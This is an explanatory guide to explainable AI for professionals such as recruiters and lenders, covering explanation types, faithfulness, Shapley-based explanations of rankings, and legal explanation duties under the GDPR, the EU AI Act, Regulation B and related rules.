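# Explainable AI for professionals who must justify machine-assisted decisions

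## What an explanation is and who relies on it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. The name is fairly recent, but the problem is older. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points back to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s that already had a large component for explaining its advice. Interest has grown with machine learning because many of the models that predict best are too complicated for anyone to follow. The field matters to professionals who act on such outputs and must answer for the result, including clinicians, lenders, recruiters, fraud analysts and caseworkers in public agencies.

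A recruiter has one post to fill and more applications than she can read. Software compares each application with the job description and lists the applicants from best match to worst. She works down from the top, invites a few people to interview and rejects the rest. Later, a rejected applicant writes to ask why. She can look up his place on the list, and perhaps his score, but neither explains why he was rejected.

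Recruiters at Jobindex, the agency that runs Denmark's largest job portal, already work in much this way. According to *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), they see a list of suggested candidates before searching the CV database themselves, then contact the people they shortlist to encourage them to apply. A candidate the system leaves off the list may never hear of the vacancy unless the recruiter's own search finds their CV.

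### Scores, rankings and who decides

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a job application, into a prediction. The recruiter may receive that prediction as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and *The Rules of the City of New York* gives a hiring example of each. A score is a number for one applicant, such as a rating of estimated technical skill. A ranking orders applicants, for instance by how well their cover letters match the job description. A recommendation is a suggested decision, such as whether to offer an applicant an interview.

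A threshold is a cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes how employers use one. Applicants with high scores may go on to an interview, while the employer may reject those below the threshold before a human recruiter has looked at them.

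Each of these forms needs different reasons. An applicant's score can stay the same while his rank falls because stronger people applied that week. A ranking also doesn't show whether two neighbours on the list are almost tied or far apart. And the model may have had nothing to do with the outcome. Martens and colleagues note that an AI system often combines its models with business rules, including lists of cases to block or let through. If such a rule removed the applicant for lacking a work permit, an explanation of his score would not explain why he was removed.

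The recruiter also needs to know whether the software made the decision or only advised her. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* separates automated decision-making (ADM), in which a system decides without meaningful human involvement, from decision support, in which the output only helps a person decide. The ICO accepts that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, because employers sometimes let a tool built for support make the decision. New York City's rules depend on how much weight the employer gives the output. They apply if the employer relies on the score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgement.

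The recruiter's ranked list is advice for the applicants whose files she reads and weighs, but it decides the outcome for everyone below the point where she stops reading, whatever the vendor calls the product. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system as if it were operating on its own. The distinction between advice and automated decisions has legal consequences, and the ICO suspects in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers with automated recruitment are making solely automated decisions.

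### The main kinds of explanation

An explanation is information given with an AI output to show why the system produced it. Some tools provide none. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes software that monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest, but does not indicate what in the call triggered the alert. Any explanation also has to suit a particular audience. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) define explainability in their specification TS 6254 as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour.

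People rarely want a full causal explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, Miller (2017) argues that people ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, and expect one or two selected causes in reply. Miller calls the alternative that did not happen the foil. When the rejected applicant asks why she shortlisted someone else rather than him, the foil is his being shortlisted. The answer depends on which candidate he is compared with. He may lack experience compared with the top candidate, but only a certificate compared with the last person on the shortlist.

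Explanations come in five main kinds, each of which answers a somewhat different question.

| Kind | What the reader receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each input, showing how much it moved the output | The applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal of the loan. |
| Counterfactual explanation | A difference in the input that would have changed the output | With a payroll certificate, the applicant would have made the shortlist. |
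| Similar past cases | Earlier cases with a similar output | Here are three earlier scans that the system also marked as suspicious. |
| Readable rules | The rule or formula behind the output | Flag any large claim that arrives within two weeks of the policy's start. |
| Written reasons | Sentences naming the main factors | The role matches your Python skills, but it is on site and you prefer remote work. |

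The loan example comes from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), which adds the counterfactual that the applicant would have got the loan if he were 50 or younger. Nobody can act on that, so Górski distinguishes it from explanations that name a step a person could take, such as cancelling some credit cards. The age counterfactual is still useful as evidence, because it shows the applicant that the model penalises age, and he can use that in a legal challenge. Challenging a decision as mistaken is called contestation, while changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time is usually called recourse. An explanation that helps with one may not help with the other.

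Some hiring tools offer several kinds of explanation together. *GESA* (2025) presents a system for matching candidates to roles. It gives administrators a comparison, which shows why it preferred one candidate over other qualified people, and a counterfactual, which shows what would make an unselected candidate competitive. The comparison comes closer to answering the question in the applicant's letter, but the counterfactual would help him more with his next application.

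Readable rules and written reasons can also work as a pair. *JobMatchAI* (2026) describes a job-matching platform that scores each pairing of a candidate *c* with a job *j* by a weighted sum:

$$U(c,j) = \sum_{f} w_f \cdot \phi_f(c,j)$$

Here *f* runs over six factors: skill, experience, location, salary, company, and the similarity in meaning between the texts. Each φ is the pair's score on one factor, between 0 and 1, and each *w* is that factor's weight. If skill had a weight of 0.3 and a candidate scored 0.9 on it, skill would add 0.27 to the total. Users can change the weights with sliders and watch the result change. A language model receives the factor scores only after this calculation and turns them into a short paragraph, like the one about Python and remote work in the table. It therefore cannot raise anyone's ranking, but its paragraph could still stress the wrong factor. The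 formula is not fully interpretable either, because the similarity factor depends on embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained model uses to represent the meaning of a text.

### Local and global, interpretable and post-hoc

A local explanation concerns one output, such as this applicant's score. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all cases, for example how much weight it generally gives to experience. The recruiter cannot safely rely on a global explanation to answer the applicant's letter. Experience may carry the most weight overall but have played no part in his rejection, because he had plenty of it.

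Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. A points-based scorecard is the clearest example. Short decision trees usually qualify too, as does logistic regression, which weights and adds up the inputs to estimate a probability. Górski adds that such models are understandable in principle to someone with enough training. A statistician may be able to follow a logistic regression that most recruiters could not.

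A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the fact to a model whose workings nobody can read directly. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, builds a small substitute model around a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, collects the original model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. In one of Hildt's clinical examples, researchers used LIME to mark the regions of a brain scan that contributed most to a prediction of Alzheimer's disease.

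The substitute only approximates the original model, so it can be wrong about how that model works. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model did. Martens and colleagues give an example of an unfaithful credit explanation, which cites "employment stability" when the model never used it. A lender who repeated that to a customer would be giving a false reason in good faith. This danger is much smaller with an interpretable model because its calculation can serve as the explanation, although someone still has to put it into words the customer can follow.

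Writers do not agree on the terms. Some use "interpretable" only for models that people can read and "explainable" for those that need a post-hoc method to explain them, while others, including ISO and IEC, use "explainability" for both.

### Four audiences, four questions

Developers use explanations to check whether the model works as intended, find bugs and improve the training data, and they can handle a lot of technical detail. Professional users ask the narrower question of whether to follow the model's output in a particular case. A recruiter, for example, knows hiring but usually not machine learning, and has a few minutes for each file.

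The person affected asks why the decision went against them, and whether it was a mistake or something they could change. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". Models often rely on proxies, which are inputs that are only correlated with what matters, so a person may learn the true reason for the denial but little about why they are not credit-worthy. Similarly, the rejected job applicant may learn what lowered his score and still not know whether he could have done the job.

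Regulators ask whether the organisation followed the rules and can prove it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), following earlier work by Langer and colleagues, lists a separate fifth group, deployers, who are the organisations that put a system to use. In the hiring case, the deployer is the employer, whose main concern is being able to satisfy the regulator.

An explanation that suits one audience can fail another. Detail that helps a developer can overwhelm an applicant, and an explanation simple enough for the applicant may not satisfy a regulator. The recruiter both receives an explanation from the software and then has to give her own reasons to the applicant, her employer and possibly a court.

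Those people often want a justification from her. Miller and Górski both distinguish this from an explanation. An explanation shows why the system produced its output, while a justification gives reasons showing that a decision was right, or permitted under the rules that govern it, however anyone reached it. A decision can have a faithful explanation but no justification. For example, a faithful explanation of Górski's loan refusal would name the applicant's age, which may be what makes the refusal impossible to justify.

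### Following the advice, and following it too far

Before the recruiter justifies a decision, she has to decide how far to rely on the list. Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, as when the system puts a poorly qualified applicant near the top and she invites him anyway. Underreliance means rejecting advice when it is right, as when an unusual CV leads her to strike out a strong candidate whom the system placed high. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

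All three terms describe behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates them from trust, which is an attitude. A caseworker may distrust a system and follow it anyway because the job requires it. The paper also adopts a demanding definition of appropriate reliance, the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". By that standard, a recruiter who accepts every suggestion from a very accurate system gets good results without relying on it appropriately, because she would accept bad suggestions just as readily.

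The definitions assume that someone can establish which advice was wrong. A biopsy may show whether advice based on a scan was wrong. An employer can't check advice about most applicants this way, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have done the job. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes a similar obstacle for the law, where it is difficult or even impossible for many decisions to identify the outcome an unbiased person would have reached.

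Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The EU's AI Act names it and describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier call that wording convenient for lawyers but a simplification of decades of psychological research. The wording also confuses the tendency with the behaviour, and the two need separate names because automation bias is only one cause of overreliance. The EDPS describes another, in which staff notice a doubtful recommendation but let it stand because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. A recruiter in that position has already seen the evidence against the ranking, so a better explanation of the score would do little to change her decision.

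## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

The applicant who wrote to ask why the recruiter rejected him may have a legal right to an answer. That right, and what the answer must contain, depend on where he lives, what kind of decision it was and how much of it the software made. Other laws don't help him directly. Some require a company to keep documents for a regulator, and others require the software's maker to give the recruiter enough information to review the software's output.

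In the European Union these duties come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 adds a right for borrowers. In the United States, Regulation B sets out what lenders must tell people they turn down, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software that counts as a medical device. Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has issued Guideline E-23 on the risks of relying on models.

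Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The second is some AI in products regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

| Rule | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they must supply | Applies from |
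|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation controlling the data | The person affected | An explanation of how an automated decision came about | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | The organisation controlling the data | The person affected | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, probably with little effect before December 2027 |
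| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The borrower | An explanation of the credit assessment, and a human review | 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| Regulation B | The lender | The credit applicant | The specific main reasons for a refusal | In force since the 1970s |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The provider | The deployer and its staff | Information and controls for interpreting and overriding the output | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
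| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | Its workers, the people affected and the authorities | Notice that the system is in use, competent oversight and logs | As for Articles 13 and 14 |
| FDA criterion on independent review | A developer seeking exemption from device rules | The health professional | The basis for each recommendation | In statute since 2016, with new guidance in January 2026 |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions | The supervisor | Records of each model, its risks and its review | 1 May 2027 |

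### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting without human intervention. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

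That list does not include an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, which is not binding by itself. But Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or the reasons for one person's result. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union have settled much of this.

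The first case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A person whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave the person their score and a general outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency would owe no explanation and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

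The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that ranks job applicants for an employer. If the recruiter rarely departs from the ranking, it may itself be the decision, and her involvement at the end would not remove the applicant's right. The court gave no figure for what counts as strong reliance, so an employer that says its recruiters decide for themselves would benefit from recording how often they depart from the ranking.

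The second ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score, but the score indicated very good credit standing and so could not explain the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, yet the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the judgment because they thought she had already received enough information.

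A second Austrian court then asked an expert what information the woman who had been scored needed. The expert listed the data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

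The Court of Justice held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in her case. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court also held that a model's complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining it.

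The judges described a counterfactual explanation without using the term. They suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. They were discussing the kind of profiling in her case, not approving counterfactuals in general. A single statement such as "with a higher income you would have passed" would also not tell her what other data the agency had used.

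The word "actually" also makes the faithfulness of an explanation a legal matter. The court held that the agency had to explain any difference between the favourable score it had sent her and the assessment behind the refusal. A plausible account of a different calculation therefore does not meet the duty. The judgment does not discuss post-hoc methods such as LIME, but an organisation that passes on their output would be wise to have evidence that the substitute model matches the original in that person's case.

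Dun & Bradstreet had claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access where an answer would reveal a business secret. The court rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The authority may read the formula while the person affected receives only a plain description.

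The same procedure applies when an answer would reveal personal data about other people. This matters for ranked lists, because an applicant's place depends partly on the other candidates, and the recruiter can't simply send him their files. He may be able to learn how the system compared candidates without learning who the others were.

### The AI Act's right, and when it starts

Article 86 of the AI Act can apply to decisions in which a person played a real part. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers any decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. That person must consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but does not have to prove the harm first.

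The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For the recruiter, this means also explaining her own part, because a breakdown of the applicant's score would show what the software contributed but not why she followed it. Explaining the main elements of a decision is also closer to justifying the decision than to explaining a score.

Annex III covers some professions better than others. The Austrian regulator RTR confirms that it includes systems for screening and filtering job applications. It also includes systems that score creditworthiness or assess eligibility for public benefits. The entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a customer whose payment a fraud analyst blocks may have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Most diagnostic software is high-risk only under the medical device laws listed in Annex I, so patients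 don't have that right either.

Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 will not apply where a person can obtain the explanation under the GDPR. In practice, a person would rely on the GDPR when a decision was solely automated and on Article 86 when a human took part in it.

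BEUC wants explanations to help people find breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and then complain to the national market surveillance authority. It argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should guide how courts read Article 86, because both concern a right to an explanation that exists to protect other rights. The argument from purpose is good, but the GDPR provision concerns the logic of the automated processing, while Article 86 concerns the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer could therefore argue that Article 86 requires less technical detail.

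The date from which people can use this right is less clear. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the rules on classifying high-risk systems and most of the duties of providers and deployers. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

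Article 86, in Chapter IX, has applied since 2 August 2026. The amended Article 113 sets that as the general starting date, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions it lists.

The right may have had almost nothing to apply to, because it covers high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, has been postponed. On the most natural reading, no system counts as high-risk until 2 December 2027, so an employer can refuse a request made before then.

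An applicant could answer that Annex III already names recruitment software, and that legislators postponed three sections but not this article. The reasons for the delay also fit his request poorly, since a recruiter needs no technical standard to describe how she reached a decision. But Annex III does not settle which systems are high-risk. Article 6 exempts some that pose no significant risk, although never those that profile people, as software that ranks applicants usually does. The employer's argument fits the wording better. A rejected applicant who writes before December 2027 should rely on the GDPR if he can.

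Another limit may last beyond that date. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators (including deployers) of high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III starts to apply only if the design later changes significantly. Read literally, an employer that installs ranking software in 2026 and never changes its design could remain outside Article 86 for as long as it uses the product. The Omnibus also extends this exemption to further copies of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefits claimant may have to wait until then for an explanation from an agency with an old system.

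Some countries have also been slow to appoint anyone to hear complaints. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that only a few member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point. The guidance BEUC asks for may be slow to come too. The Omnibus revises the Commission's task of writing guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but does not mention Article 86.

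### Reasons for refusing credit

People who apply for credit generally have stronger rights than people who apply for jobs. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer also takes part. The borrower can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express a view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

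The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. A directive does not by itself bind a private bank, so borrowers must rely on the national law that implements it. Where that law is in place, a borrower has little need for Article 86, which applies only where this kind of right is not already provided elsewhere.

The American duty is much older and requires less. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The rule applies whether a person, a scorecard or a machine learning model refused the application, so nobody has to establish how automated the decision was.

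The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way to choose the reasons from a points-based scorecard. The lender takes applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark and works out their average points on each factor. For each factor *f* it then calculates a gap:

$$\text{gap}_f = \text{average points of applicants who just passed} - \text{this applicant's points}$$

The lender cites the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the comparison group. Suppose applicants who just passed averaged 45 points for income, 30 for time in their job and 40 for existing debts, while the applicant received 20, 10 and 38. The gaps are 25, 20 and 2, so the lender would cite income and time in the job. The commentary also allows a comparison with the average for all applicants, which could rank the factors differently. The comparison group works like Miller's foil, since the reasons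 depend on it.

A complex model doesn't assign fixed points to each factor, so a lender using one has to obtain the reasons another way, often from a feature attribution. The commentary requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered or scored, which is close to the faithfulness requirement in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The two differ in how much the person learns. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it allows the lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, a notice can cite "length of employment" without stating how long would have been enough.

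The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it warned lenders that they could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that they could not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if the real reason was something else. The circulars are guidance and create no duties of their own. The statute and Regulation B require specific reasons, so lenders would still owe them if the bureau withdrew both circulars.

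### A basis for review by the professional

A rejected applicant needs reasons after the decision, but the recruiter needs information before it, while she can still disagree with the ranking. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and the circumstances in which it may cause harm.

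The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to explain its output. This wording leaves room for a system with no built-in explanations. The Act does not oblige providers to use an interpretable model or to attach a post-hoc explanation to every result. A vendor might comply with good documentation and training material, but it would still have to show that deployers could interpret the ranking.

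The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse an output. These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Neither article expressly requires the provider to show that recruiters catch more bad rankings with the information than without it.

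Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority matters for staff who are afraid to override the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also sets out a duty to inform workers and their representatives before an employer uses a high-risk system in the workplace. Another paragraph covers job applicants, who are not yet workers, by requiring deployers to notify people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. The notice does not explain the decision, but without it an applicant may never know to ask how the system was used.

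These duties are all in the postponed part of the Act. A weaker duty already applies under Article 4, which covers AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI competently. Article 4 originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, organisations only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

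In 2016 the US Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees its developer from the FDA's device requirements. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions about a patient, and not analyse medical images or signals. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

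Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance on these criteria, a developer seeking to meet the one on independent review should describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how it arrives at a recommendation and what evidence supports it. A doctor advised to change a drug dose, for example, should be able to see the relevant patient data and the clinical reasons, and reach her own view. A score alone would give her little to review. This rule does not give the patient a right to an explanation.

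Developers can also choose not to seek the exemption, or their software may not qualify for it. Software that reads scans fails the criterion on images however well it explains its output, so the FDA regulates it as a device. A radiologist may therefore have an authorised product that marks a suspicious area without giving reasons. The FDA assesses such products for safety and effectiveness, and an explanation is one of several things that might help to show that they meet both standards.

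### Documents for the regulator

Regulators want to know about the system as a whole. Under Article 11 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must draw up technical documentation that shows they comply and gives the authorities the information they need to check. The original Act let small and medium-sized companies provide this in a simplified form. The Omnibus extends that option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a turnover of no more than €150 million. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which allows an investigator to reconstruct what the system did.

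Article 11 gives the applicant no right to see this file, but the file may still help him. Under the amended Article 77, a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can obtain the file through the market surveillance authority if it needs the file for its work. The body could then examine whether the ranking disadvantages older applicants in general, which an explanation of one person's score could not establish.

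Canada's Guideline E-23 belongs almost entirely to this type. OSFI published it in September 2025 and expects banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions to follow it from 1 May 2027. They must keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, and have people independent of its developers review it. They must also monitor each model until they retire it. The guideline expressly covers AI and machine learning, and its requirements increase with the risk a model poses.

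An insurer could follow all of this and still have nothing suitable to send a customer who asks why her premium rose. Its file might contain the model's design, its error rates and the reviewer's objections, but she wants to know which few facts about her raised the price. Conversely, a lender could send every refused applicant accurate reasons, and its supervisor would still not know whether anyone had tested the model on the kind of people who now apply.

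## How a ranked list is explained

An applicant's score depends on his own file, but his place on the list also depends on everyone else's. A recruiter who explains only the score has not explained why the applicant missed the shortlist. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with eight college applicants. The college ranks them by 0.4 × school grades + 0.4 × test result + 0.2 × essay, and interviews the top four. Dia is third with a total of 4.4. A better essay would raise that total to 4.6, but Dia would still be third, because the two applicants ahead also have 4.6 and keep their places in a tie.

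The weights can mislead too. The essay has the smallest weight, yet ranking the applicants on the essay alone puts the same four people on top in the same order. Their grades and test results are so similar that the essay largely decides who comes first. An admissions officer who told a rejected applicant that the essay counted least would be wrong about the result, even though the essay has the least weight in the formula.

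### Shapley values

Most methods for explaining ranks build on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In an explanation, the players are the inputs and the proceeds are the model's output. Imagine revealing a candidate's inputs to the model one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders:

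$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* inputs, and *S* is a group of inputs that the model already has, not including input *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the output when the model has only the inputs in *S*, so the square bracket is the change in output from adding input *i*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

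A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the method masks the input by replacing the candidate's real value with a substitute. The substitute may be the pool average, a fixed reference value or a series of values from other candidates. In the last case, the method averages the resulting outputs. The choice of substitute matters because every attribution is a comparison with it. Masking can also create impossible candidates, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of experience.

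The order in which inputs are revealed matters when they interact. Suppose a model adds up a candidate's merits and divides the total by ten if the candidate lacks a required licence. The reference candidate has merits totalling 1 and no licence, and scores 0.1. The candidate being explained has merits totalling 2 and a licence, and scores 2. Revealing the merits first adds 0.1 to the reference score, and revealing the licence then adds 1.8. Revealing the licence first adds 0.9, and the merits then add 1. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.55 for the merits and 1.35 for the licence. They add up to 1.9, the difference between the two candidates' scores.

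The number of groups doubles with every extra input, so software usually works from a sample. SHAP, the best-known program of this kind, explains scores. The calculation is slower for ranks because the software must also place each altered candidate among the rest. Pliatsika and colleagues needed about 33 minutes to explain one person's rank exactly in a dataset of about 3,500 people with ten inputs each. Sampling and storing earlier results cut this to under ten seconds with almost no loss of accuracy.

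### Why B ranks above A

Suppose a recruiter's software scores applicants on three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the pool averages 0.5 on every input. Applicant B ranks just above applicant A.

| Input | Weight | A | B | B compared with the average | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Skills | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Grade | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
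| Score or total | | 0.73 | 0.79 | +0.29 | +0.06 |

Because this score is a weighted sum, the inputs don't interact, and each input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average. For B's experience, that is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. A standard explanation of B's score would show the fifth column, which makes experience look like the main reason for B's success.

But A has more experience than B. The last column replaces B's values with A's instead of with the averages, and there experience counts against B. B ranks higher because of the grade. With A's grade of 0.5, B would score 0.71 and drop below A. Both columns describe the model accurately, but a recruiter who told A that B ranked higher because of experience would be giving a false reason.

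In a real ranking, strength in one area can outweigh lower figures in several others. Pliatsika and colleagues compared Georgia Tech and Stanford, fifth and sixth in a ranking of American computer science departments by publications. Georgia Tech has lower figures than Stanford in artificial intelligence, theory and interdisciplinary work, and ranks higher only because of its strength in systems research.

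In the example, subtracting A's Shapley values from B's gives the same answer as comparing the two directly. According to *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (2022), this works only if the preferences fit a single ranking, and in practice they rarely do. A panel of recruiters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those choices, so a model of them needs a method that explains each pair directly.

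### Explaining the whole list

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, distinguish three kinds of explanation for rankings. A pointwise explanation shows why one item received its score, as the fifth column of the table does for B. A pairwise explanation shows why one item ranks above another. A listwise explanation shows which inputs produced the order of the list or its top few places. RankingSHAP was an early method for listwise explanations.

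It masks the same input for every candidate at once and gives them all the same substitute value. If everyone has the same grade, grades can no longer separate them, and any change in the order shows how much the grades mattered. The method then has to express the change as one number, because the Shapley formula can only divide up a number. Heuss and colleagues mainly use Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

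A tau of 1 means that the order has not changed, and −1 means that it has reversed. A list with only A and B has one pair. If both receive the average experience, B stays ahead by 0.64 to 0.53. If both receive the average skills, B still leads by 0.73 to 0.70. But if both receive the average grade, A leads by 0.73 to 0.71, and tau falls from 1 to −1. The full Shapley formula, with a tie counted as zero, gives −2/3 for experience, +1/3 for skills and +4/3 for the grade. These values measure how much each input supports the displayed order, rather than points of score.

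Heuss and colleagues tested the method on a made-up talent search. They describe two models that use the same inputs: skills, experience, grade, university and whether the candidate meets the job requirements. The unbiased model uses the university only to convert grades from different marking schemes to a common scale. The biased model also multiplies the scores of graduates from one disfavoured university by 0.7. It multiplies the score of anyone who does not meet the job requirements by 0.1, except for graduates of a favoured university.

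A list of the two most important inputs would probably be the same for both models, because university and job requirements matter in each. The sizes of the attributions can distinguish the models, since the biased one gives the university more weight than the requirements.

The researchers then ran the biased model on five lists of candidates. On one list, everyone met the requirements, so meeting them could not affect the order. RankingSHAP correctly gave this input a value near zero, while ordinary SHAP still marked it as important because it raised every candidate's score. On another list, the best-qualified candidate came from the disfavoured university. Of the three methods tested, only RankingSHAP gave the university more importance for this list than for an ordinary one.

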